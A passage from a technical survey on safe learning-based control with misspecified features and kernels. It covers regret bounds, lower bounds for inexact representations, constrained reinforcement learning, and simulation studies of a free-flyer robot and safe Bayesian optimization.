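A last-layer model can have a proportional bound if both the unknown part of the true dynamics and the features are zero at the target and change smoothly around it. The free-flyer's unknown dynamics meet this condition because, without thrust, a robot at rest stays at rest whatever its payload. The features may not, because the networks of Lew and colleagues include constant offsets in each layer, but designers could subtract the features' value at the target to make them zero there. An unknown wind or a tilted floor would still break the condition, because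 it pushes a resting robot by an unknown amount. Proportional bounds also help little far from the target, where obstacles usually are.

### When a wrong basis is better than none

Linear systems with a wrong basis have errors of this proportional kind, and for them there is a precise account of what mismatch costs. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, study the system

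$$x_{t+1}=A^\star x_t+B^\star u_t+w_t, \qquad [A^\star\ B^\star]=\sum_{i=1}^{d_\theta}\theta_i^\star\,\Phi_i^\star ,$$

where the matrices $\Phi_i^\star$ form a basis and $w_t$ is noise. The learner knows only an estimate $\hat\Phi$ of the basis, for example from earlier data on related systems, and adapts the weights. This is the linear counterpart of last-layer adaptation.

They measure misspecification by the subspace distance $\rho=\|\hat\Phi^\top\Phi^\star_\perp\|$, where $\Phi^\star_\perp$ spans the orthogonal complement of the true subspace. This is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces. It is 0 if the estimated basis can express the same matrices as the true one and 1 if some direction in the estimated subspace is orthogonal to the true subspace. Unlike $\Delta$, $\rho$ doesn't depend on which states the system visits.

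The algorithm is designed to keep a quadratic cost of states and inputs low. Its regret after $T$ steps is its total cost minus $T$ times the average cost of the best controller. It starts with a controller that is known to stabilize the system and works in periods that double in length. At the end of each period, it fits the weights by least squares and designs a new controller as if the fit were exact. If the state or the new controller becomes too large, it returns to the initial controller permanently.

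Lee and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\rho$, the expected regret is at most

$$c_0\log^2T+c_1\sqrt{d_\theta d_u}\,\sqrt T\log T+c_2\sqrt{\rho}\;T ,$$

where $d_u$ is the number of inputs. Here, the learner adds random exploration to its inputs throughout. The last term grows linearly because a wrong basis leads to a slightly wrong controller at every step, and because the exploration noise never falls below a level set by $\rho$. If ordinary operation already excites all the weights, the learner needs no extra exploration, and the bound improves to

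$$c_1\log^2T+c_2\,\rho^2\,T$$

with different constants. For $\rho=0.01$, $\sqrt\rho$ is 0.1 and $\rho^2$ is 0.0001, so good excitation can greatly reduce the cost of the same mismatch.

A learner that starts without a basis has regret of order $\sqrt{d_u^2d_xT}$, where $d_x$ is the number of states. This regret has no term linear in $T$, so it eventually falls below the regret of a learner using the wrong basis. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this happens after a time proportional to $1/\rho$ with the first bound and $1/\rho^4$ with the second. Halving the misspecification would make the wrong basis useful for twice as long in the first case and 16 times as long in the second.

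Lee and colleagues simulated a linearized cart-pole system with 20 unknown entries, which a basis built from the system's physical structure reduced to 5 weights. They perturbed this basis by 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. In each case, the regret started much lower than without a basis but later became higher. A basis learned from five related cart-pole systems was 0.20 away from the true one and behaved the same way. When they added a direction that required constant exploration, a distance of 0.05 was enough for the regret to quickly exceed the regret without a basis. The simulations didn't meet the strict conditions of the theorems, but they followed the predicted trends.

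The learner might get both advantages by estimating the full matrices alongside the weights and switching to the full estimate once it is more precise than the bound on $\rho$. Lee and colleagues suggest this to remove the linear term, but leave it to future work, along with nonlinear features. A robot could similarly collect data for a richer model while it operates with 32 features. But low regret wouldn't be enough to ensure safety, because the quadratic cost includes no obstacles or hard limits.

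### What a recent guarantee assumes instead

Prajapat and colleagues avoid a finite feature map. They assume that each component of the dynamics lies in the RKHS of a known kernel and has a norm of at most a known number $B$. These approaches make quite different demands on the true system:

| Work | True dynamics | Known safe behaviour | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lew and colleagues | Exact weighted sum of learned features | Set that is invariant for every real system | Safety at all times |
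| Sinha and colleagues | Linear part plus an exact weighted sum of features | Invariant set for every disturbance considered possible | Safety and stability |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear, with a basis close to the estimated one | Stabilizing initial controller | Low expected regret, no constraints |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Kernel function with norm at most $B$ | Set that is invariant for every model considered possible | Safety and near-optimal performance |

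The algorithm looks for a plan that is safe under every model still possible and that would reach poorly known states under at least one of them. If the robot reaches those states, it learns about them, and if it ends up elsewhere, it learns that the model was wrong somewhere along the way. Because every plan yields information, the robot needs only a finite number of plans to learn the dynamics to a chosen tolerance, as far as noise and safety allow. In addition to invariance, the proof requires that the robot can move between any two states in the safe set within a fixed time under every model still possible.

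With a universal kernel, this assumption is weaker than assuming exact features, but $B$ now takes the place of $\Delta$. If the designer understates $B$, the confidence bounds are too narrow, and the safety proof fails at the same step, which requires the true dynamics to be among the models that the planner checks.

Prajapat and colleagues note that their approach also works with other models that have a valid error bound. A last-layer model with a known $\Delta$ and the enlarged confidence set would meet the safety requirements, given a safe set that is invariant for all the models in the enlarged set. The proof that learning finishes also requires the squared scaling factor of the confidence bounds, times the information gain $\gamma_n$, to grow more slowly than the number of plans $n$. The term $\Delta\sqrt t$ makes the squared factor alone grow in proportion to the amount of data, so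 the proof can still work for coarse tolerances, but not for tolerances below a floor of order $\Delta\sqrt{\gamma_n}$. The robot would remain safe, but it might never learn its dynamics well enough for the plans that the theorem guarantees.

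## Lower bounds on learning with inexact features

The allowances for feature mismatch in the last two sections come from proofs about particular methods, mostly least squares, and a better method might need smaller ones. A lower bound limits how much better any method could be, by proving that for every algorithm there is some problem in a given class on which it needs many trials or has a large error. This is a worst-case result, so a particular robot may be much easier to handle.

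Most lower bounds for inexact features concern two simplified problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option, and no choice affects later rounds. In episodic reinforcement learning, each choice moves the learner to a new state, and a new episode starts after $H$ choices, where $H$ is called the horizon.

### One good option among a million

Suppose that one option in a million has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. Without features, a learner can only try them one by one, which takes about 500,000 trials on average even without noise. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) constructed features that fit the rewards to within a modest error everywhere but do nothing to narrow the search.

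In its simplest form, the construction gives each option $i$ a feature vector $\phi_i$ of length 1, such that any two vectors are nearly orthogonal:

$$|\phi_i^\top\phi_j|\le\Delta \quad\text{for all } i\ne j .$$

If option $i$ is the good one, the weights $\theta=\phi_i$ predict a reward of exactly 1 for it. For every other option, the true reward is 0 and the prediction is between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The representation error is therefore at most $\Delta$ whichever option is good. Because the same vectors work in every case, they give no information about which option is good, and a trial with reward 0 rules out only the option tried.

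Only $d$ vectors can be exactly orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $d$. Du and colleagues prove this by drawing $k$ unit vectors at random. Two of them overlap by more than $\sqrt{8\ln k/d}$ with probability at most $1/k^2$. There are fewer than $k^2/2$ pairs, so at least half of all such draws contain no pair that overlaps by more. Suitable vectors therefore exist whenever

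$$d\ge \frac{8\ln k}{\Delta^2} .$$

For $k=1{,}000{,}000$ options and $d=1{,}000$ features, this gives an error of $\Delta=0.33$. Lattimore and colleagues use the same lemma to prove that any learner then needs at least $(k+1)/2$ trials on average, as many as it would need with no features.

An error of one third is large for a spike of height 1, since a single constant feature already approximates the spike to within one half. Approximating it to within 0.1 takes about 11,000 features.

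### From one choice to a long sequence

The main results of Du and colleagues extend this to reinforcement learning. For model-based learning, they assume that the features approximate every transition probability and every expected reward:

$$\left|P(s'\mid s,a)-\psi(s')^\top\phi(s,a)\right|\le\Delta, \qquad \left|\mathbb E[R(s,a)]-\beta_h^\top\phi(s,a)\right|\le\Delta .$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state, while $\psi$ and $\beta_h$ play the role of weights. The total reward of an episode is at most 1. The theorem states that for some problems of this kind, any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best, with probability 0.9, needs a number of episodes of order

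$$\min\left\{|\mathcal S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\Delta^2/16}\right\},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The last term reaches $2^H$ when $\Delta$ is about $3.3\sqrt{H/d}$. Above this threshold, the number of episodes doubles with each additional step in the horizon.

The hard case is a binary tree. The learner goes left or right at each state, so the number of possible end states doubles with each added step, reaching $2^{H-1}$. Each episode visits one end state, and the nearly orthogonal features don't reveal which single end state gives a reward. For $H=20$, the proof shows that the learner needs at least 470,000 episodes.

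The theorem holds even if the learner knows the whole tree and can jump to any state, because the difficulty comes entirely from the unknown reward. This limits what the theorem implies for the controllers of Lew and colleagues, which are given the obstacle positions but not the robot's dynamics. The one-step construction applies more directly if the options are pairs $z=(x,u)$ of a state and an input, and the "reward" is $g(z)$, the unknown part of the dynamics. Then one pair in a million gives the robot an unexpected kick, and $\Delta$ has the same meaning as in the rest of the safety analysis.

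Du and colleagues also note that their condition on the transition probabilities may be weak, because it limits the error in each probability separately. With a million possible next states, small errors can add up to more than 10,000, although the probabilities add up to only 1. Some algorithms need only a polynomial number of episodes if the features are accurate in total variation, which adds the errors over all next states.

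### When features do help

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, trace the problem to uninformative features. Anyone can generate the nearly orthogonal vectors without knowing anything about the rewards. A small error is therefore no evidence that features are useful if random vectors could achieve the same error, which they can when

$$\Delta\sqrt d\ge\sqrt{8\ln k} .$$

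At the other extreme, if $\Delta\sqrt d\le 1/100$, Van Roy and Dong prove that a learner can find an option within 1/4 of the best in at most $3d\ln(1+1/(d\Delta^2))$ trials. The learner always tries the option whose predicted value varies most across the remaining weight vectors. For 1,000 features and $\Delta=0.0003$, the bound is about 28,000 trials, regardless of the number of options.

The product $\Delta\sqrt d$ matters because only a limited number of vectors can be almost orthogonal. By Welch's inequality, fewer than $2d$ unit vectors can have overlaps of at most $1/\sqrt{2d}$. With overlaps this small, the construction has too few vectors to hide one option among a very long list.

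Lattimore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how large a shortfall $\tau$ from the best option the learner will accept. A spike of height $\tau$ can hide behind overlaps of $\Delta/\tau$, so for some feature maps and a long enough list of options, the learner needs at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\,\frac{\Delta^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

trials. But if the learner accepts any $\tau$ above $2\Delta(1+\sqrt{2d})$, least squares on the well-chosen test points described earlier is enough for every feature map. For $d=1{,}000$, the two results give:

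| Accepted shortfall | Trials in the worst case |
|---|---|
| $2\Delta$ | at least 18 trillion |
| $3\Delta$ | at least 530,000 |
| $5\Delta$ | at least 74 |
| $92\Delta$ | at most about 7,750 |

The factor $\sqrt d$ in the error floor of regression is thus partly unavoidable. Reaching an error close to $\Delta$ may require a number of trials that grows exponentially with $d$, whereas for an error of about $\sqrt d\,\Delta$ the number grows only slightly faster than $d$.

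The exponential formula never exceeds 24 trials for the free-flyer's 32 features, so this construction is not an obstacle there. It matters for feature maps with hundreds or thousands of outputs.

### The amplification for a given feature map

Designers who already have a feature map can derive a lower bound on its worst-case error. Suppose they test $q$ inputs without noise. Let $\lambda$ be the largest value that a weighted sum of features can reach at any input if its absolute value is at most 1 at every tested input. Multiplied by $\Delta$, that sum stays within $\pm\Delta$ at the tested inputs and reaches $\lambda\Delta$ at an untested one. The true function can differ from the scaled sum by up to $\Delta$ at each input, so it can be 0 at every tested input and $(1+\lambda)\Delta$ at the untested one. It could equally be $-(1+\lambda)\Delta$ there, and no algorithm can distinguish the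 two cases using these tests.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this bound holds even for the best choice of $q$ tests, and that the same number of tests can achieve any error above $(1+2\lambda)\Delta$. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a curve, the value of a line through the origin doubles between the last tested input, 0.5, and the prediction at 1, so $\lambda=2$ and no method can guarantee an error below $3\Delta\approx0.10$. The tighter allowance for least squares was 0.14, so a better method could improve on it only a little.

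### The cost over many steps and many tasks

In sequential problems, the factor $\sqrt d$ remains even if the features are accurate in total variation. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* for a misspecified linear Markov decision process (MDP), where transition probabilities and rewards are only approximately weighted sums of features. Their learner moves along a chain of states, and each action slightly changes the probability of jumping to a state that gives a reward of $1/H$ in every remaining step. That probability is within $\zeta$ of a linear function of the action. Each state in the chain is therefore a bandit problem with inexact features, and the learner has to solve about $H/2$ of them.

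Over $T$ episodes, any algorithm has an expected regret (total shortfall from the best policy) of order at least

$$d\sqrt{HT}+HT\sqrt d\,\zeta$$

on some problem of this kind. The first term would be there with exact features, and its share per episode shrinks over time. The second adds the same amount in every episode. Since an episode pays at most 1, the second term can only have this size while $H\sqrt d\,\zeta$ is below about 1. For $H=20$, $d=32$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the formula gives 0.11 per episode, but the proof includes a constant factor of 0.02, so it describes the scaling better than the actual loss.

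Hu and colleagues also study $M$ bandit tasks that share a representation, which resembles learning features from many payloads. Each task has $d$ raw features, but $k$ combinations of them approximately describe all the tasks. Learning these combinations jointly reduces the regret from noise by a factor of up to about $\sqrt{d/k}$. The regret from misspecification remains of order $\sqrt d\,\zeta$ per task and round, and their lower bound has the same term. More training tasks can improve the estimate of a shared representation, but they cannot remove the error that arises when the representation is too small for the tasks.

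### What this implies for certifying a constraint

These theorems are about earning reward, so their implications for constraints are an inference. The earlier example of a million state-input pairs illustrates them. Suppose a kick above 0.5 would push the robot into an obstacle, and at most one pair gives a kick of 1.

If the spike is equally likely to be anywhere, finding it with 95% probability takes 950,000 tests. A reward learner that stops before finding the spike misses a reward, but a designer who does so may certify an input that causes a crash. In a bandit problem, the trial that finds the spike is a success, whereas for the robot it is the accident. The robot therefore cannot do this search during operation, and the designers would need a simulator or a test stand that reproduces the hazard.

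The robot doesn't have to certify every input, though. It can use only inputs that designers have tested, or those whose predicted kick plus a margin stays below the limit. By the argument about cancelling gaps, a margin below $(1+\lambda)\Delta$ cannot be valid in the worst case. With well-chosen tests and no noise, a margin of $\Delta(1+\sqrt{2d})$ is always enough. If the limit leaves a slack of $s$ above the prediction, designers can certify the input when

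$$\Delta\le\frac{s}{1+\sqrt{2d}} .$$

For a slack of 0.02 metres per second, this allows a $\Delta$ of 2.2 millimetres per second with 32 features and 1.2 with 128. Quadrupling the number of features therefore helps only if it cuts the representation error nearly in half. The factor $\sqrt d$ somewhat lowers a reward learner's performance, but in a constraint it determines whether the robot may move at all.

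### Constrained learning with inexact features

Published results on constrained reinforcement learning show the same dependence on slack. In a constrained MDP, a policy must maximize one expected total, such as reward, while keeping another above a threshold. The slack $s$, known as the Slater constant, is the most by which any policy can exceed the threshold.

Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, carry a representation error through the whole analysis. They assume that the features approximate the expected totals of every policy to within $\omega$. Their algorithm may then violate the constraint by an amount of order

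$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\omega}{(1-\gamma)^2 s},$$

plus a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly future rewards lose weight, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. To avoid any violation, the algorithm aims for a stricter threshold, and the error has to fit into the difference. This works if

$$\omega\le\frac{\epsilon\, s^2(1-\gamma)^3}{1+\sqrt{\tilde d}},$$

where $\tilde d$ is $d$ up to logarithmic factors. With $\gamma=0.95$, totals can reach 20. For $\epsilon=s=1$ and $\tilde d=32$, the features must be accurate to about 0.00002, a millionth of the full range. This condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a better algorithm might tolerate more.

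*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes exact features, but its theorem has a similar condition. The algorithm meets the constraint strictly if its error in planning and evaluation is at most $s/6$. Enough samples can always achieve this when the features are exact, but inexact features would leave some error that more samples could not remove. If that remaining error were above $s/6$, the theorem would no longer apply.

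Both results limit an average, so a single run can still go badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) requires every action to be safe with high probability. The algorithm starts from a known safe action and adds others only if their estimated cost plus a confidence width is below the limit. The safety guarantee assumes that transitions, rewards and costs are exactly linear in the features.

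More recent work on strict safety makes the same assumption. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents its method for exactly linear rewards and constraints, with a known, strictly safe policy. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) comes closest to meta-learned controllers, since its tasks share a learned representation and each action must earn at least a set fraction of a baseline's reward. Its safety proof also treats the reward as exactly linear.

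Other work requires less accuracy from the model. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) trains a policy against the worst case in a set of transition models. If the computed worst case is inaccurate, the bound on the constraint violation grows by an error term, so the violation stays limited but need not be zero. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), a robot can stay safe even if its true next state lies outside the predicted set, as long as the set always contains a state that is at least as dangerous. A model that overestimates every braking distance would meet this condition. The condition is weaker than requiring an accurate model, but checking it still requires knowledge of the true dynamics, and an unmodeled push towards an obstacle would violate it.

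*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows each option an error proportional to its shortfall from the best option, so the model must be accurate near the optimum but can be crude elsewhere. This assumption avoids the regret of order $\Delta$ per round that is unavoidable when the only assumption is a uniform error bound $\Delta$. For a safety constraint, the natural counterpart would be to assume that the model becomes exact at the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. That would be hard to justify for features trained without regard to where the boundary lies.

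### Why most physical systems are easier

The lower bounds allow the true function to be any function within $\Delta$ of the feature space, including one with isolated spikes. In most physical systems, nearly all of these functions are impossible.

Smoothness is one reason. If inputs range from 0 to 1 and $g$ changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, a spike of height 1 extends at least 0.1 to each side. Ten evenly spaced tests that all read 0 then rule out any spike above 0.5. The drift bound of Prajapat and colleagues makes a similar assumption through its regularity constants. The tree of Du and colleagues has no such notion of distance, and neighbouring end states have nothing in common. But even with smoothness, the number of tests grows exponentially with dimension. With the free-flyer's nine state and input variables, the same grid would need a billion.

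Known structure helps more. The free-flyer's payload has four hidden parameters, and no combination of mass, inertia and centre of mass produces a kick at a single input and nothing elsewhere. A measurement at low thrust therefore also gives information about high thrust. Structure can even make learning easy when $\Delta$ is large, which a guarantee based only on $\Delta$ would not reflect. When the wall's position is unknown, the representation error is half the contact force for any number of features, yet ten tests that each halve the interval locate the wall to within a thousandth of the range.

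Some hazards do resemble the worst case. A loose cable that catches the robot at one position and heading produces a sudden force there and none elsewhere. This force is not smooth, and the payload's parameters don't describe it. Designers have to rule out such a cable by inspecting the workspace, because neither a better algorithm nor more data from other positions would reveal it.

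## Simulation experiments with wrong features and wrong kernels

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true dynamics, so they could calculate $\Delta$ and vary it. Most published simulation studies instead compare how often different controllers succeed. These comparisons show that wrong models cause failures, but it is harder to tell how many of those failures come from the features.

### Learned and random features on the free-flyer

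Lew and colleagues tested their free-flyer carrying unknown payloads on 250 randomized problems across four obstacle layouts. With $\delta=0.1$, at least 90% of runs should respect every constraint and end in the goal region. They compared their 32 meta-learned features per state component with 128 random Fourier features, whose length scales and prior they calibrated offline. A third controller used the learned features but treated the average weights as exact when planning and never explored. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each requirement.

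| Noise | Controller | Avoided obstacles | Respected state limits | Reached goal | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Learned features | 97.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| Low | Random features | 84.0 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| Low | Learned features, average weights | 39.6 | 99.6 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| High | Learned features | 92.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| High | Random features | 84.0 | 95.6 | 65.2 | 54.4 |
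| High | Learned features, average weights | 58.8 | 99.6 | 39.2 | 37.2 |

With 250 runs, the sampling error of these percentages is at most about six points either way, so chance can't explain a gap of more than 30 points between learned and random features.

A run also counts as a failure if the robot stops outside the goal region without hitting anything, so many of the failures weren't accidents. Lew and colleagues don't report how the kinds of failure overlap, but their percentages give a range for the number of unsafe runs. At low noise, the controller with random features failed in 101 runs. It hit an obstacle in 40 and exceeded a state limit in 6, so between 40 and 46 runs were unsafe (16% to 18%), and the other 55 to 61 only missed the goal. With learned features, 9 to 12 runs were unsafe (about 4% to 5%). At high noise, 40 to 51 runs were unsafe with random features and 19 to 21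 with learned ones. The controller with random features therefore exceeds the 10% allowance even if only unsafe runs are counted, but by much less than its overall success rate suggests.

The planner sends the robot to the goal only if the whole tube ends inside the goal region, so a robot that is sent and misses has left its tube. The controller with random features explored once in every run, while the one with learned features explored 2.3 to 2.4 times on average. With random features, the planner's uncertainty estimate apparently shrank too early, as can happen in misspecified regression.

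### Whether the features were to blame

Lew and colleagues attribute the poor results to substantial violations of the capacity assumption. This is plausible, but they didn't measure $\Delta$ for either feature map, and the two controllers differed in other ways.

One difference is the prior, and if it was too narrow for the random features, the planner would have been overconfident even with a small $\Delta$. The number of features also matters because the planner approximates its tube by sampling weights from the confidence set. If it spreads 1,000 samples evenly over the surface of an ellipsoid, the furthest sample in a given direction typically gets about 53% of the way to the edge in 32 dimensions, but only about 28% in 128 dimensions. The same number of samples therefore underestimates the tube more severely with 128 features.

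Lew and colleagues suspect that this underestimation caused most of the low-noise failures with learned features. The success rate in that setting stayed at about 93% whether $\delta$ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, so the failures probably didn't come from the statistical risk that $\delta$ controls. A small representation error could produce the same pattern.

The simulated robot would allow a much cleaner test. In the equations that Lew and colleagues simulate, the acceleration along the first axis is

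$$\dot v_x = \frac{F_x}{m}+\frac{p_y}{mJ}\left(\tau-p_xF_y+p_yF_x\right)+\frac{p_x}{m}\,\omega^2 ,$$

where $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the forces, $\tau$ is the torque, $\omega$ is the angular velocity and $(p_x,p_y)$ is the offset of the centre of mass. The simulator multiplies this acceleration by the three-second time step to get the change in velocity. The payload's parameters appear only in the coefficients, so four features, $F_x$, $F_y$, $\tau$ and $\omega^2$, are exact for every payload. The same four also suffice for the other velocity components.

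An experimenter could start with these features, for which $\Delta=0$, and add errors of known size to the simulated dynamics while keeping the prior, the number of features and the sampler the same. If the number of unsafe runs grew with the error, representation error would be the cause. To test the random features, the experimenter could replace each payload's dynamics with their best fit by the 128 random features, so that the features represent the dynamics exactly. Any remaining failures would have to come from the prior or the sampler. Lee and colleagues varied the error of a basis in their cart-pole simulations, but they measured cost and had no safety constraints.

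This simulation is also an easy case for meta-learning because four features fit the dynamics exactly, and the network only has to approximate three linear functions and a square. The network's high success rate is therefore weak evidence about families of dynamics that no small set of features fits, such as those of a robot whose thrusters turn with its body during a time step.

The controller that planned with average weights did better at high noise than at low noise, probably because its planner left more room for the larger disturbances and this room also absorbed some of the error in the weights. The repaired safety proof uses the same effect when it adds $\Delta$ to the disturbance range.

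Sinha and colleagues also compared feature maps in their simulation of a quadrotor in wind. With meta-learned features and a meta-learned prior, the controller reached a low control cost on its first flight. Two other versions needed several flights, although both had already received 200 samples from the test wind. One used meta-learned features with a hand-set prior, and the other used no meta-learning. Here too, the priors differed along with the features, and the comparison measured control cost instead of safety.

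### A biased measurement and two estimators

Sinha and colleagues did introduce a mismatch of known size in a smaller experiment, which has only two unknown weights:

$$y = w_1\sin(4x_1)+w_2\tanh(x_2)+v .$$

Both true weights were 0.5, the inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise $v$ was uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. The experiment compared Bayesian linear regression with a set-membership estimator, which keeps every pair of weights consistent with all the measurements and noise of at most 0.4. When the model was correct, the set-membership estimator found accurate weights faster.

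Sinha and colleagues then added a bias of 0.05 to every measurement. The set of feasible weights shrank until it excluded the true weights, and after 13 measurements it was empty. Bayesian regression performed much as before, and they conclude that it is the more practical estimator for real applications.

The collapse occurs because, with the bias, the measurement error lies between −0.35 and 0.45, and any error above 0.4 permanently rules out the true weights. On average, one measurement in 16 has an error this large, so the chance of ruling out the true weights is 57% within 13 measurements and 80% within 25. Allowing for errors of up to 0.45 would have prevented the collapse, but choosing that limit requires a bound on the mismatch.

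An empty set at least reveals the error, as with the intersected confidence sets in the section on safe trajectories, and the controller can then switch to its backup. The greater danger is a set that no longer contains the true weights but isn't empty yet. Bayesian regression never gives a warning like the empty set, because it produces a posterior no matter how badly the model fits.

The experiment also doesn't show that regression is safe under mismatch, because a constant bias is almost harmless here. Both features are odd functions and the inputs are symmetric around zero, so a constant is uncorrelated with either feature and doesn't shift the fitted weights on average. A gap of the same size that switched sign with $\sin(4x_1)$ would shift $w_1$ by about 0.067, regardless of the amount of data. After the experiment's 25 samples, this shift would be about one standard error and hard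 to notice. After 400 samples, it would be almost four standard errors, and the usual 95% interval would nearly always exclude the true weight.

### Safe Bayesian optimization with an understated norm

For kernel models, the doubtful assumption is the bound $B$ on the function's RKHS norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when $B$ is wrong.

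They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 that engineers use for tasks such as tuning a controller on a real machine. An unknown function $f$ gives the performance of each setting, and a setting is safe if its performance is at least $h$. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe. It tries a new one only if a lower confidence bound at a safe setting, combined with a limit on the slope of $f$, shows that the new one is safe too. The confidence interval is $\mu_t(x)\pm\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, with

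$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\log\det\left(I+K_t/\lambda\right)+2\log\frac1\delta} .$$

Here, $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the model's assumed noise variance, and $K_t$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings. Without noise, the error at $x$ can be as large as the true norm times $\sigma_t(x)$. If the true norm is 10 and the designer assumes 2.5, the error can therefore be four times the interval's half-width.

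Fiedler and colleagues report that every SafeOpt implementation they know of replaces this formula with a heuristic, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They first tested the constant 2 on random functions with norm 10, using 100 noisy observations from a quarter of the input range. On average, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the heuristic worked far better for some functions than for others.

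They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. In the runs that used the formula, they set $\delta=0.01$, so at most 1% of runs should have been unsafe. Performance is the percentage of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's maximum that a run covered. The last row is for LoSBO, an alternative described below.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
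|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta_t=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

When the norm was understated by a factor of four, the average rate of unsafe runs was still below 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function with a norm of at most $B$, and a user who tunes one machine has only one function. For the worst function, the rate was 13 times the allowed rate. A designer who tested the same setting on typical functions could easily conclude that it was safe.

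With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, but in almost a third of them the algorithm did not explore at all. Doubling $B$ raised this share to two thirds. A designer who wants the algorithm to be useful therefore has a reason to choose a small $B$, even though overstating the norm is safe.

### Why engineers cannot derive the bound

Fiedler and colleagues argue that no known method turns realistic engineering knowledge into a value for $B$. Some formulas work for any kernel and compute the norm from exact function values at more and more points. Engineers have only noisy measurements, and even exact values at finitely many points generally give only a lower bound. For many common kernels, the norm is also a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, with more weight on high ones. This explains why wiggly functions have large norms, but an engineer can't calculate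 the integral from a machine's masses and speed limits.

Choosing a very large bound $B$ does not solve the problem, because the algorithm gets stuck and nobody can judge which values are large enough. The designer cannot find $B$ by trial and error either, since SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even one unsafe trial is unacceptable. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that it is currently impossible to ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice as long as they depend on this bound.

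### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It requires a limit $L$ on how steeply $f$ can change and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. If an earlier test at $x'$ gave the measurement $y$, LoSBO may try $x$ when

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h .$$

The true value at $x'$ is at least $y-E$, and $f$ can fall by at most $L\,|x-x'|$ between $x'$ and $x$. If the bounds $E$ and $L$ are both correct, LoSBO never tests an unsafe input. LoSBO uses the kernel model only to choose which safe input to try next, so a wrong norm or kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

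In the experiment above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and the best final performance, even though SafeOpt with $B=10$ had the correct norm. But Fiedler and colleagues gave both algorithms a valid slope limit $L$, which they computed by finding the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%. A real user would have to derive $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. If the true slope were twice the assumed one, a step that should use up exactly the available margin could use up twice that margin.

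The main advantage of a slope limit over $B$ is that an engineer can at least interpret it, because it bounds how sensitive performance is to a change in the settings. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting it can safely reach, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep SafeOpt's confidence intervals and estimate $B$ during the search. The norm of the fitted function typically approaches the true norm from below, so using it directly as the estimate would be too optimistic. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) trains a neural network on random functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the norm of the fit and the density of the data.

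PACSBO then compares the predicted norm with the norms of new random functions that fit the measurements collected so far. The estimate must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin, which shrinks as the number of random functions grows. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such functions. PACSBO also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the data, because a function may be smooth where the algorithm is searching and irregular elsewhere.

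Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use a different assumption, that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, a value near the top of many random norms probably exceeds the true one. The theorem has two parameters, because the random functions themselves may be unrepresentative. With confidence $1-\kappa$ in the draw of random functions, the estimate exceeds the true norm with probability at least $1-\gamma$, provided that the number $m$ of random functions satisfies

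$$(1-\gamma)^{m-1}\left(1+\gamma(m-1)\right)\le\kappa .$$

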